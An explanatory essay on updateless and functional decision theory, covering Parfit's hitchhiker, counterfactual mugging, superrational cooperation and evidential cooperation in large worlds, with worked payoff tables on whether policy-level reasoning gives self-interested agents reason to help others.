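# Updateless and policy-level reasoning about whom to help

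## What does it mean to choose a policy rather than an act?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and believes. Most of the field deals with single acts, where the agent works out what each act available in its situation would lead to and picks the best one. A smaller literature deals with policies, which are rules chosen in advance that settle what the agent will do in every situation it might face. Philosophers were already writing about policies in the 1990s, and since 2009 much of the work has come from artificial intelligence researchers. The two ways of choosing usually give the same answer. Where they differ, an agent that chooses by policy may give something up and get nothing in return, and some writers argue from this that even a selfish agent has reason to help others.

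The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is a standard example of the difference. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Elias Schmied, 2026) describes a traveller who is running out of water in a desert and has no money with him. A driver who can predict people's behaviour almost perfectly finds him, and will take him to the city only if he predicts that the traveller will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver has no way to enforce the payment. He gives the traveller the lift, and the traveller is now standing at a cash machine. The traveller's best act is to keep his money, since the rescue has already happened and paying can only make him poorer. But his best policy is to pay, because the driver would have left a man who keeps his money to die in the desert.

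A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every situation the agent might face. Only one situation matters here, standing at the cash machine, so the traveller has two policies, to pay or to keep the money. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it learns which situation it is in. Judging a choice *ex ante* means using the prior, and judging it *ex post* means judging it after the agent learns its situation. Paying is better than keeping the money ex ante, by the value of the traveller's life minus $1,000, but worse ex post, by $1,000.

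Hardly anyone disputes that the traveller should bind himself in advance if he can. Examples of such a *precommitment* include leaving money in escrow and tying oneself to the mast before the sirens come within earshot, a classical example that Stuart Armstrong (2017) recalls in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. People disagree about what the traveller should do if he never had the chance to bind himself. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that an agent can get exactly the same results without binding itself, provided it acts as it would have wanted to bind itself to act.

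### The counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging*, a post by Vladimir Nesov (2009) on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a case in which the payer, unlike the hitchhiker, gets nothing in return. Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tells someone that it tossed a fair coin and is asking her for $100 because the coin came up tails. Had it come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she is someone who would pay the $100 on tails. Omega can predict what she would do on tails even if the coin lands heads.

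| Policy | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when Omega asks | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100. After the coin has landed, there is no $10,000 to gain, and paying costs $100.

Nesov rules out the obvious reasons to pay. Omega gives no warning, so the person could not have signed a contract with a third party under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses. The offer will never recur, so paying does not build a reputation. Nesov also stipulates a deterministic coin, so that a believer in parallel universes cannot take comfort in a richer version of herself existing in roughly half of them.

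Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is fallible. Suppose that being a payer raises the chance that Omega predicts payment by *d*. Before the coin is tossed, the policy of paying has an expected gain of ½ × *d* × $10,000 and an expected cost of ½ × $100, so it is better if *d* is more than one percentage point.

Under orthodox decision theory, refusing to pay is rational. Preston Greene's dissertation *Rationality and Success* (2013) describes the standard theory as demanding that agents privilege their perspective at the moment of decision, when paying the $100 gains them nothing. Philosophers writing on resoluteness discuss whether a rational agent can stick to a plan that it would now prefer to drop, and Chrisoula Andreou surveys their arguments in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Schmied offers a compromise, though not the framing Schmied prefers, which concedes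 that paying is irrational at the moment of payment and treats policy-level choice as loyalty to a very general commitment that every agent does well to make as early as possible. This compromise suggests that the dispute is partly about how to use the word "rational", but a real disagreement remains about someone who had not made any commitment before the coin fell.

### Updateless choice as a formula

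A few months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai (2009) turned the case for paying into a general theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai modelled the agent as an algorithm, S, that receives an input X (everything it remembers and perceives) and returns an output Y, and the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. By choosing Y, the agent chooses how every program that runs S on X will unfold. It also affects every program whose course depends on what S would return for X, such as the one Omega uses to make its prediction. The agent skips the usual step of revising its probabilities in light of X. It can ignore a program that never gives it X, but only if nothing in that program depends on what S would return for X.

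The theory came to be called *updateless decision theory*, or UDT, and the name now covers a family of theories. The rule at their centre is to choose the policy that is best by the prior and to keep to it after learning more:

π* = argmax<sub>π</sub> Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w) · U(o(w, π))

Here π is a policy and w is a possible world, meaning a way things might be apart from the agent's own choices. The mugging has two possible worlds, heads and tails. The term o(w, π) is the outcome if the agent follows π in w, and U is the agent's utility function, which measures how good that outcome is. P(w) is the prior probability of w. Σ<sub>w</sub> adds up the probability-weighted utilities over all worlds, and argmax<sub>π</sub> selects the policy with the largest total, π*. Benja Fallenstein (2014) explained these components one at a time in *SUDT*, a simplified version of Dai's theory.

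An agent that updates would use P(w | s) instead of P(w), where s is the situation it observes. Once Omega has asked for the money, the probability of heads given s is zero, so the $10,000 drops out of the sum and refusing comes out $100 better. In the updateless sum, heads keeps its weight of one half. McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that the algorithm finds the best mapping from inputs to outputs before it receives any input, and then only has to look up the answer.

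An agent that chooses a policy can still respond to evidence, because a policy can assign different acts to different observations. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white. Before each draw the agent must state the probability of red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. The policy with the best average score is to state the share of red among the balls that remain, which is what an ordinary Bayesian would do after updating. Choosing a policy and updating lead to different results only when what the agent would do in one situation affects how it fares in another.

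Which policy is better depends heavily on the agent's prior. A commenter under Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If an agent starts with probability *p* of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* of meeting Omega, paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only while *p* is below about one third. Which prior an agent ought to use, and how much it may learn before fixing that prior, is a separate dispute.

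Dai's first version of the theory chose an output for each input separately, and an agent that does this can fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Experimenters toss a coin, show it to the agent, and let it choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that chooses separately for each face may take $10 because it expects its counterpart to do the same, while an agent that picks the whole policy at once takes $20 on both faces. Dai fixed this in February 2010, and the formula above includes the fix.

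### Three theories and an exact copy

Paying Omega makes sense only if the payer's choice is connected in some way to a prediction Omega has already made. Decision theorists disagree about what kind of connection should count, and often argue the point with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her exact copy. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), the two sit in separate rooms without communicating, and each knows that the other reasons just as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

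*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act expected to cause the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the outcome must depend on the act causally, not merely evidentially. Nothing the agent does in her room affects what happens in the other. Whatever her copy does, defecting brings her an extra $1,000, so she defects. Her copy reasons the same way, and they leave with $1,000 each.

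*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act one would be most glad to learn one will perform. If the agent learns that she will cooperate, she also learns that her copy will, which is worth a million dollars, so she cooperates. This reasoning relies on *acausal influence*, which is how much more likely she thinks another agent is to make a choice if she makes the same one, even though her choice doesn't cause the other's. An exact copy is the extreme case, but the argument still works when the correlation is a good deal weaker. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) considers an opponent who makes the same move as the agent only 90 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating is then worth $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000.

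*Functional decision theory* (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, and the agent chooses the output that would be best given everywhere that function runs. Two calculators will both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other, and the choices of the two prisoners are linked in the same way. So a functional agent cooperates with her copy. She differs from the evidential agent when a correlation does not come from a shared function. In the "smoking lesion" problem, for example, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, whereas a functional agent smokes because the lesion is not computing her decision. Nobody yet has a full theory of what would follow if a given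 function returned a different output, which is a weakness of FDT. MacDermott and colleagues think that an updateless form of EDT, which needs no such theory, is probably an adequate substitute.

### Counting influence and declining to update

FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, combines two ideas that people often treat as one. The first is to count acausal influence when evaluating a choice. The second is to decline to update, which means to keep judging policies by the prior after making an observation. An agent can accept either idea without the other, as MacDermott and colleagues show by pairing the copy case with a problem called Transparent Newcomb. In this problem, the agent sees two open boxes, one of which holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99 percent of the time, predicted that she would take only that box if she saw it full. Otherwise it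 is empty.

An agent who can see the million learns nothing more about the boxes from her own choice, so an ordinary evidential agent takes both, as a causal agent does. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the big box empty. Such agents average $11,000, against $990,010 for one who has bound herself to leave the $1,000 behind whenever the million is there. This sort of comparison does not persuade Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), an academic decision theorist. In *On Functional Decision Theory* he holds that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, even though irrational agents are mostly the ones who end up rich. He is evaluating the choice in front of the agent, while his opponents evaluate her whole pattern of behaviour.

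| Theory | Transparent Newcomb | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | takes both boxes | defects |
| EDT | takes both boxes | cooperates |
| Updateless CDT | takes one box | defects |
| Updateless EDT | takes one box | cooperates |
| FDT | takes one box | cooperates |

In the middle rows, an updateless causal agent leaves the $1,000 behind because her policy causes the prediction, but she still defects against her copy because her policy does not cause the copy's policy. An ordinary evidential agent takes the $1,000 and cooperates with her copy.

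The mugging draws on both ideas, as varying when the agent is asked to commit shows. In LessWrong's entry, Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a simulation. Before the scan, a causal agent will agree to pay, since her decision will affect the simulation. After the scan she refuses, even if she has not yet heard how the coin fell, because she ignores any correlation between her choice and the simulation. An evidential agent who believes in that correlation agrees at either time, and refuses only once she hears "tails", because she then stops considering the world where the coin landed heads. An updateless agent continues to consider that world.

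If Omega predicts by simulation, the person who hears the request might herself be the simulation, in which case paying would cause the $10,000 to arrive. According to the same entry, causal and evidential agents who reason this way can end up paying. But this reasoning cannot replace updateless choice in general, at least for causal agents. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that, in at least one simple decision problem, no theory of self-location meeting certain conditions will lead a causal agent to the policy that is best ex ante.

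### Who gains when the agent pays

In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, the man who pays is also the man who got the ride. In the counterfactual mugging, the person Omega asks for $100 only loses money, and the benefits go to other possible selves. LessWrong's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* marks this difference with the label "mixed-upside".

Whether she should accept that depends on what she cares about. The formula yields $4,950 only if U gives weight to money in a world that she now knows is not hers. A commenter on Fallenstein's post described an agent who cares only about the world he inhabits. Such an agent refuses Omega, and Fallenstein agreed that he should, reasoning that decision theory takes an agent's values as given and does not correct them. Even exact copies may not share goals. Armstrong notes that two identical agents who each want "everything to me" share preferences only in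 wording, since each wants any gain for herself.

In the dilemma with a copy, Soares and Fallenstein say explicitly that the agent cares nothing for her opponent's payoff and cooperates to raise her own, although the other prisoner does get a million dollars. In the usual reading of the mugging, we assume that the self who sees heads and the self who sees tails want the same things, so it is worth one losing $100 for the other to gain $10,000. This gives a reason to make sacrifices for another version of oneself, but so far no reason to help a stranger with different goals.

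## Why would choosing a policy give a self-interested agent a reason to help others?

Choosing a policy can give a self-interested agent a reason to help others in three ways, through prediction, similarity or position. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a traveller who cares only about himself has reason to be someone who pays the driver $1,000, because the driver can predict whether he will pay. Similarity matters because two agents who reason alike will probably choose alike, so each can expect help if it gives help. Position means an agent's place in a structure of who can help whom. An agent that chooses its policy before learning whether it will be able to help or will need help may do best with a policy of helping.

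### Similarity and the donation game

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Caspar Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates similarity with a game adapted from the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply C (cooperate) or D (defect) without talking to one another. Replying C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen players, while replying D adds $5 to the player's own payoff. Each player cares only about her own bank balance, and they all learn from the letter that they think in similar ways about strange problems like this one.

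| | The other 19 all reply C | The other 19 all reply D |
|---|---|---|
| She replies C | $38 | $0 |
| She replies D | $43 | $5 |

A player gets exactly $5 more from D than from C, whatever the others reply. This is the dominance argument for defecting. If all twenty players accept it, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each by all choosing C.

The dominance argument compares a player's two options while holding the other nineteen replies fixed. But if the others are exact copies of her, as in the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, they cannot reply C while she replies D. She therefore cannot get the $43, and is choosing between $38 if everyone replies C and $5 if everyone replies D. Near-copies who differ only in some childhood memory, or in the font of the letter they received, would almost certainly still give the same reply as her.

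In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) called agents who cooperate on these grounds "superrational". He compared the players to schoolchildren in different counties who each divide 507 by 13. A child who first writes 49 and then corrects it to 39 will also change her mind about what the others have written, without thinking that her correction changed their answers.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this about arithmetic and still defect. She can agree that ideal reasoners will all give the same reply, but think it will be D because they will all find the dominance argument. A player can get from "we will all reply alike" to "so I should reply C" only if she treats what her reply reveals about the others as a reason for giving it. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about that step, and no experiment can settle the disagreement. As Oesterheld points out, if someone cooperates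 with her copy and collects the money, the causal theorist will answer that the copy would have cooperated anyway, so defecting would have earned her more.

Similarity also stops a player from making an exception for herself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis, who decides that the rational policy is for everyone to cooperate unless their name is Dennis. Players who think as he does will each exempt their own name, so everyone will defect.

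Hofstadter tried a version of the game on twenty of his friends in 1983, with money from *Scientific American*. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice counted in a prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and when a defector faced a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each.

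Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, and he thought that those who did had the wrong reasons. One tossed a coin, and another did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh, who defected, came close to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that he was typical, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much. He had used his own mind to predict everyone else's, but he left his final decision out of the prediction. The results are weak evidence of how superrational players would behave, because the letter had not stressed that everyone was to decide by reason alone, as Hofstadter later wished it had.

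### How much correlation is enough?

Real agents are not copies, so it matters how similar they have to be. Take two agents who face the same choice with the same stakes. Helping costs the helper *c* and is worth *b* to the one who receives it. Let P(C|C) be the probability I give to the other agent's cooperating if I cooperate, and P(C|D) the probability I give to its cooperating if I defect. Then:

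Value of cooperating = P(C|C) × *b* − *c*

Value of defecting = P(C|D) × *b*

Cooperating is better when

*b* > *c* / [P(C|C) − P(C|D)]

The difference in the denominator is my acausal influence on the other agent. Suppose the other agent helps with probability 0.8 if I help and 0.2 if I don't. The difference is 0.6, so the benefit has to be more than 5/3 of the cost. If helping costs me $3, I should help when the help is worth more than $5. If it is worth $6, my expected payoff is 0.8 × $6 − $3 = $1.80 from helping and 0.2 × $6 = $1.20 from not helping. With an exact copy the difference is 1, so any benefit larger than the cost is enough. As the difference approaches zero, the required benefit grows without limit.

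More players make the condition easier to meet. In Oesterheld's donation game, a player who gives up $5 gets evidence about whether each of nineteen other people will send her $2. If each of them is more likely to give when she gives, and by the same amount, she should give when that difference in probability is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

The same quantity appears in evolutionary biology. In *Redefining Fitness* (2025), a paper on the mathematics of natural selection, relatedness is the probability that a cooperator's partner cooperates minus the probability that a defector's partner does. When it is zero, cooperation never emerges in the prisoner's dilemma. These probabilities describe how often cooperators actually meet, whereas those in the threshold above are an agent's expectations before it decides. Oesterheld notes that if two similar agents both chose the same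 option every time, a statistical record would show no correlation between their choices, because neither varied. Each agent's choice would still be excellent evidence about the other's.

### What a policy adds

If an ordinary evidential agent believes the letter, she will cooperate in the donation game without thinking about policies. Policies matter once she learns something about the other players. In Oesterheld's variation, she takes her postcard marked C to the post office, where a clerk with an almost perfect record of predicting these games tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Her reply now gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she changes it to D. The clerk has said much the same to everyone else, and they have switched to D too. They would also have switched if he had told them that everyone was cooperating.

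Each player benefits from having the information, but the players as a group are worse off for it. If a player had chosen the policy "reply C whatever the clerk says" before going to the post office, she would have had reason to expect similar players to choose it too. An updateless agent acts as though she had chosen that policy in advance, even if she never considered it.

Updateless agents can expect more correlation with others than agents who update. The link between two people's choices is weakened in large part by what each already knows about the other, such as how people usually play these games. An updateless agent judges her policy by a prior that does not yet include such facts, so she still learns a good deal about others' choices from her own.

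People seem to cooperate less in a prisoner's dilemma when they know what the other player has done. Oesterheld cites experiments in which participants defected 97 percent of the time when told that the other player had defected, 84 percent when told that the other had cooperated, and only 63 percent when told nothing. Superrational reasoning would produce this pattern, but psychologists usually attribute it to irrationality, and Oesterheld doubts that people have strong superrational intuitions in everyday life.

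### Being predicted

Prediction can give an agent a reason to help even someone it has nothing in common with. The other agent must be able to tell, with some accuracy, what I will do, and treat me better if it expects me to help. Suppose a neighbour is deciding whether to lend me a van, which would save me $50. In return she wants help next week that will cost me $20, and I am about to leave town for good, so my reputation is not at stake. If being someone who returns favours raises the chance that she lends me the van from 30 to 80 percent, then being that sort of person is worth $25 to me, which is more than the $20 that helping costs. As with the hitchhiker's $1,000, this is a reason to help only for an agent that keeps to its best policy after it has had the van.

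Cooperation gets harder when each agent wants to base its choice on a prediction of the other's. To predict what you will do, I have to predict what you think I will do, and so on without end. This problem is often central to discussions of *acausal trade*, in which agents who cannot communicate cooperate by modelling each other. Oesterheld cites Barasz and colleagues, who showed in 2014 that two programs able to read each other's source code can sometimes escape this loop and cooperate. Superrational cooperation avoids the loop entirely, because I can use my own decision to predict yours. Humans can therefore do it, whereas writers usually discuss acausal trade between superintelligent AIs.

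An agent can have both kinds of reason at once, and may also care about the other agent. These reasons roughly add up. Suppose help is worth twice what it costs. A selfish agent then needs an influence of more than 0.5, whether it comes from similarity, the other agent's predictions, or both. If she also values a dollar for the other agent as much as 20 cents for herself, an influence of about 0.3 is enough. In experiments like Hofstadter's, someone who cooperates out of kindness gives the same reply as someone who cooperates because she expects to be matched, so the reply alone doesn't reveal the reason.

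### Having been in the other's place

Two strangers are about to set out on a hike, and a coin toss will decide which of them gets hurt. The unhurt hiker can spend $10 worth of effort to spare the other a $100 loss. Before the toss, each hiker expects to lose ½ × $10 = $5 and gain ½ × $100 = $50 from a rule that the unhurt one helps. After the toss, the unhurt hiker would only lose $10 by helping.

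This case resembles the counterfactual mugging, except that if the coin had landed the other way, the other hiker would have been the one deciding whether to help. A selfish hiker's willingness to help would then benefit her only if it were somehow connected to his. The two might have made an agreement, they might reason alike, or he might be able to predict her. Without such a connection, she needs a prior on which she could have been either hiker, so that a single policy covers both of them. This is a stronger assumption than the mugging requires, because there the person who would have received the $10,000 was at least another version of the person paying.

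When agents have a common origin, even a causal decision theorist can have a selfish reason to choose a cooperative policy. Oesterheld imagines that Omega tells a woman it will copy her overnight and have her play the donation game against her copies the next day, for a thousand times the usual stakes. Although she is a causal decision theorist and doesn't care about her copies, she should spend the day making herself into someone who cooperates, because her character when she is copied will cause what they all do the next day. With nineteen copies, cooperation earns her $38,000 instead of $5,000.

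Armstrong argues more generally in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) that if several agents had a common ancestor, the ancestor would want them all bound to cooperate with one another. But most strangers had no common ancestor who could have bound them, and a causal agent's commitment covers only copies made after she commits. To extend cooperation to everyone else, an agent has to choose as if from behind a veil of ignorance, and a selfish agent can reasonably ask why she should.

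### A universe with many similar reasoners

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because they usually meet more than once and so can reward and punish each other, and because they have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. He instead applies the idea to agents too far apart to interact with or observe one another. This is now called *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), and Treutlein (2023) models it formally in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

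The argument starts from the premise that the universe is probably much larger than the part we can observe and contains a huge number of civilisations that can never affect ours. Some of their members presumably think about decisions much as we do. Many of these will want different things, because the way an agent reasons does not determine its goals. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a summary of Oesterheld's idea published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives the example of two people who press a button, one to get apples and the other to get money. They face the same decision, provided they want their rewards equally badly. If I help agents with other values when doing so sets my own goals back only a little, I have evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, and that some of them are promoting my values.

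Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering is left. She can reduce it by one more unit, or she can create 100 units of value for distant agents who care about things such as art and science. Somewhere else, an art lover whose world is already full of interesting things could relieve a great deal of suffering while giving up little of what she cares about. If both help, each gets more of what she values than if neither does.

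"Self-interested" is used broadly here to mean pursuing one's own goals, whatever they are. Someone who wants only money in their own bank account gains nothing from ECL, because no distant agent can put it there. ECL appeals to agents who care about what happens in places they will never reach.

The size of the universe makes up for weak correlations. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 percent of agents have no correlation with us, and that our cooperating makes each of the rest only 1 percent more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion of these correlated agents, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. He also considers an idealised case in which all agents are perfectly correlated and face identical choices. Each can either gain *x* for itself or give *y* to each of *k* others picked at random. An agent should then give whenever *ky* is greater than *x*, which means counting a stranger's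 goals as heavily as its own.

Several theories in physics imply a large enough universe, and only one needs to be true. Space may be infinite, as it is in one of the simplest cosmological models. Under eternal inflation there are many universes with different physical constants, and under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics our universe keeps branching. In the tentative polls that Oesterheld cites, between 10 and 50 percent of physicists accepted many worlds. He adds that someone who gives a large universe only even odds should still act mainly as if it exists, because her choice matters far more if it does. This argument does not work for all values, because someone who cares about *average* welfare may have more influence in a small universe. If the universe is infinite, no act seems able to change the infinite total, but that is a problem for any view that adds up value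 across the whole universe.

### Do human choices correlate enough?

Having more agents makes it more likely that my choice is evidence about some of them only if their choices are at least partly independent of one another. Oesterheld compares this to drawing balls from a box when each draw has a one in a thousand chance of being blue, so that over enough draws, some blue balls are almost certain. But my choice might instead be evidence about either all the agents who aren't nearly copies of me or none of them. In that case, adding more agents increases how much is at stake but doesn't change the probability that my choice is evidence about them.

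Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what I do. Oesterheld shows that in a large population, this tendency can only be weak on average. If cooperation is scored as 1 and defection as 0, the average covariance between pairs of *n* agents can be as high as 1/4 but never lower than −1/(4(*n* − 1)), which is −1/76 for twenty agents.

The more serious difficulty is that my decision also correlates with those of agents who share my values. My cooperating is evidence that they are cooperating too, and so spending their resources on other people's goals instead of ours. In Treutlein's model, the gains from agents with other values have to outweigh this loss, and when there are many agents, what I produce for myself hardly matters. If I am certain that everyone who decides like me also wants what I want, there are no gains from trade.

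Suppose there are only two value systems, and each agent can produce three times as much value for the other system as for its own. If my choice influences equally many agents of each kind, cooperating gains my values three units for every one they lose. But if it influences ten times as many agents who share my values, they gain only three units for every ten they lose, so I should defect. A larger universe increases the gains and losses by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change.

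Nobody knows what that ratio is for humans. Oesterheld argues that people can use the same decision theory while wanting very different things. This shows that correlation across values is possible, but not that it is strong. CLR concedes in its summary that it may be extremely rare for two people to reason similarly enough to justify cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, since finding superrationality convincing is only a small part of how anyone thinks. DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketching a model in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not. If that is right about humans, a person who helps distant strangers mostly gets evidence that others who share her values are giving their resources away too.

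## Must the agent you help be able to help you?

In the donation game, each of the twenty players can help the other nineteen, so anyone a player helps could also help her. Ordinary reciprocity requires this, but Oesterheld argues that superrational cooperation does not. If I help someone, I have evidence that similar agents are helping too, and some of them may be able to help me even if the one I helped never can.

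The idea comes from the computer scientist Gary Drescher, who tries to reconcile choice and ethics with determinism in his book *Good and Real* (2006). Its seventh chapter contains the most extensive analysis of superrationality that Oesterheld knows of, and it strongly influenced his own.

### Drescher's argument

Drescher thinks that people sometimes have a choice about things they cannot cause. His example in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, assumes that the laws of physics fix everything that happens. A state of the universe has property P if those laws imply that Drescher's right hand will be up exactly a billion years later. If he raises his hand now, the universe had property P a billion years ago, and if he keeps his hand down, the universe did not. Raising his hand neither causes the past nor changes it. But if he wants the universe to have had property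 P, it would be silly to leave his hand down on the grounds that nobody can change the past.

Drescher treats the prisoner's dilemma the same way. Like Hofstadter, he expects two players who can both solve the dilemma to make the same move, so I can cooperate for the sake of my opponent's cooperation, even though my move doesn't cause it.

Two real players are seldom this symmetrical. But Drescher suggests that in many situations, my decision whether to help one person matches a different person's decision whether to help me. He calls this "subjunctive reciprocity" because it depends on what would be the case if I acted in a certain way. The people who help me need never find out whom I helped. He thinks I have this reason to help even if I already know that they helped me, just as he would leave the $1,000 behind in Transparent Newcomb even though he can see the million.

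An ordinary evidential agent can accept most of this but not the last claim. Once she knows that someone has helped her, her own choice gives her no further evidence about whether they did, so she still has a reason to help only if she declines to update. In his 2006 review of *Good and Real*, Tom Clark wrote that after one reading he did not find it intuitive that people can rationally act for the sake of something they know is already so. He did not count this against the argument, which he expected to need several readings.

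Drescher admitted that he was relying on intuition and had no precise theory of what would be true if an agent acted differently. He also assumed that all the players are perfectly rational and know this about one another, and he knew of no satisfactory account of people who fall short of this. Oesterheld instead argues mostly from similarity, which comes in degrees and doesn't require perfect rationality.

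### Pairs and circles

Oesterheld represents each case with a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A can benefit B. The simplest case is a mutual pair, with an arrow in each direction. If the two meet repeatedly, ordinary reciprocity can keep them cooperating, because each can reward or punish the other next time. If they meet only once, they need another reason to cooperate, such as similarity.

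In his *donation circle*, six players are arranged in a circle, and each can either give the next player $5 or keep $2 for herself. They choose without communicating, and they know they reason in similar ways. If they all give, each gets $5, and if they all keep, each gets $2. Nobody can directly repay the player who helps her, since player 2 receives from player 1 but gives to player 3.

Repetition can still help. Suppose the game runs for many rounds, the players don't know how many, and each can see what her predecessor did in earlier rounds. They might all play "tit for tat", with each player giving in the first round and then copying what her predecessor did in the previous round. If player 1 keeps her $2 in the first round, player 2 will keep hers in the second, and so on until player 6 keeps hers in the sixth, which costs player 1 $5. So if everyone else plays tit for tat, a player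 who cares enough about later rounds does best to play it too.

Player 1's punishment has to pass through five other people, which weakens this arrangement. If each of them passes it on 90 percent of the time, it gets back to player 1 with a probability of 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 percent, so keeping $2 costs her $2.95 on average for one trip around the circle. In a circle of ten people, the probability drops to 39 percent and the expected cost to $1.94, so she would do better to keep the $2.

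Superrational cooperation does not weaken in this way, because only the link between a player's choice and her immediate predecessor's choice matters. Giving costs her $2 and her predecessor's gift is worth $5 to her, so she should give if doing so makes her predecessor more than 40 percentage points more likely to give. This threshold is the same for a circle of any size.

### The donation ladder

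In the *donation ladder*, the players are on a long list instead of in a circle. Each can give $5 to the next player or keep $2. Nobody can give to player 1, and the last player has nobody to give to. The players all reason in similar ways, and for now none of them knows her position.

Ordinary reciprocity cannot sustain the giving, however often they play. Player 57's choice can affect only the players below her, and none of them can help her. But since the list is long, she almost certainly has a predecessor in much the same situation, so if she gives, she can expect to receive $5.

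Oesterheld does not say how long the list is. With 100 players, the payoffs work out as follows.

| Who gives | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Players 3 to 99 each get | Player 100 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $0 | $5 | $5 | $5 | $4.95 |
| Nobody | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2 | $2.00 |
| Everyone except player 1 | $2 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $4.92 |
| Everyone except player 100 | $0 | $5 | $5 | $7 | $4.97 |

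A player who doesn't know her position can't choose differently when she is first or last on the list. If the others do as she does, giving is worth $4.95 to her on average and keeping is worth $2. Even if their choices don't always match hers, giving is still better if it makes her predecessor, if there is one, about 41 percentage points more likely to give. Giving is also better with only two players who always choose alike. Each has an even chance of being second, so giving is worth $2.50 on average.

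A policy that can depend on position does slightly better. When any player except the last gives, she loses $2 and the next player gains $5, which raises the total by $3. Nobody comes after player 100, so if she gives, $2 is simply lost. The best policy therefore excuses her and no one else. It still requires player 1 to give, even though she receives nothing, because excusing her would save her $2 but cost player 2 $5.

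Oesterheld points out that a person's successive selves also form a ladder. I can help my future selves, who can't help me now. Even if I care only about my present experiences, I could still look after my future selves, because that makes it more likely that my past selves looked after me. Successive generations are in a similar position.

### The donation tree

In the *donation tree*, each player can either give $2 each to at least three players further down the list or keep $5 for herself. As in the ladder, players can only help those further down, so repeating the game gives nobody a reason to cooperate.

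Superrational cooperation is still possible, but with these payoffs it requires a stronger correlation between the players' choices. Suppose there are 100 players, and each gives to exactly three others, or to everyone below her if fewer than three remain. If they all give, the average payoff is $5.88, compared with $5 if they all keep. A player who doesn't know her position should therefore give only if her giving makes those above her at least 85 percentage points more likely to give. Under the best policy, the last three players now keep their money, including player 98, who could help two people but would give up $5 to provide $4.

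The players near the top also do worse than in the ladder. Even if everyone gives, player 1 receives nothing, player 2 at most $2 and player 3 at most $4. All three would be better off keeping their $5 if they knew their positions.

### When the players know their positions

Suppose that everyone on the ladder learns her position before choosing, and that the players are ordinary evidential agents, who update on what they learn. Player 1 knows that nobody can give her anything, so she keeps her $2. Player 2 can work this out and is sure of it, so her own choice is no longer evidence about player 1's, and she keeps her $2 too. Player 3 can work out what player 2 will do, and so on down the list, so all 100 players keep their $2.

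Oesterheld compares this with a well-known argument about a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat for a known number of rounds. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the second-to-last either, and so on back to the first. Many people find that conclusion unsatisfactory. The reasoning in the ladder has the same structure, except that it starts with the first player instead of the last round.

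Player 42 ends up with $2 only because he has thought about what the 41 people above him will do. Oesterheld suggests that human players might avoid this. Player 1 will almost certainly notice that she gains by keeping the money, and player 2 may notice that player 1's situation differs from her own. But someone with a two-digit number might think that the player before her is in the same situation, and so give. If players 1 to 9 kept their money and everyone else gave, the average payoff would still be $4.68.

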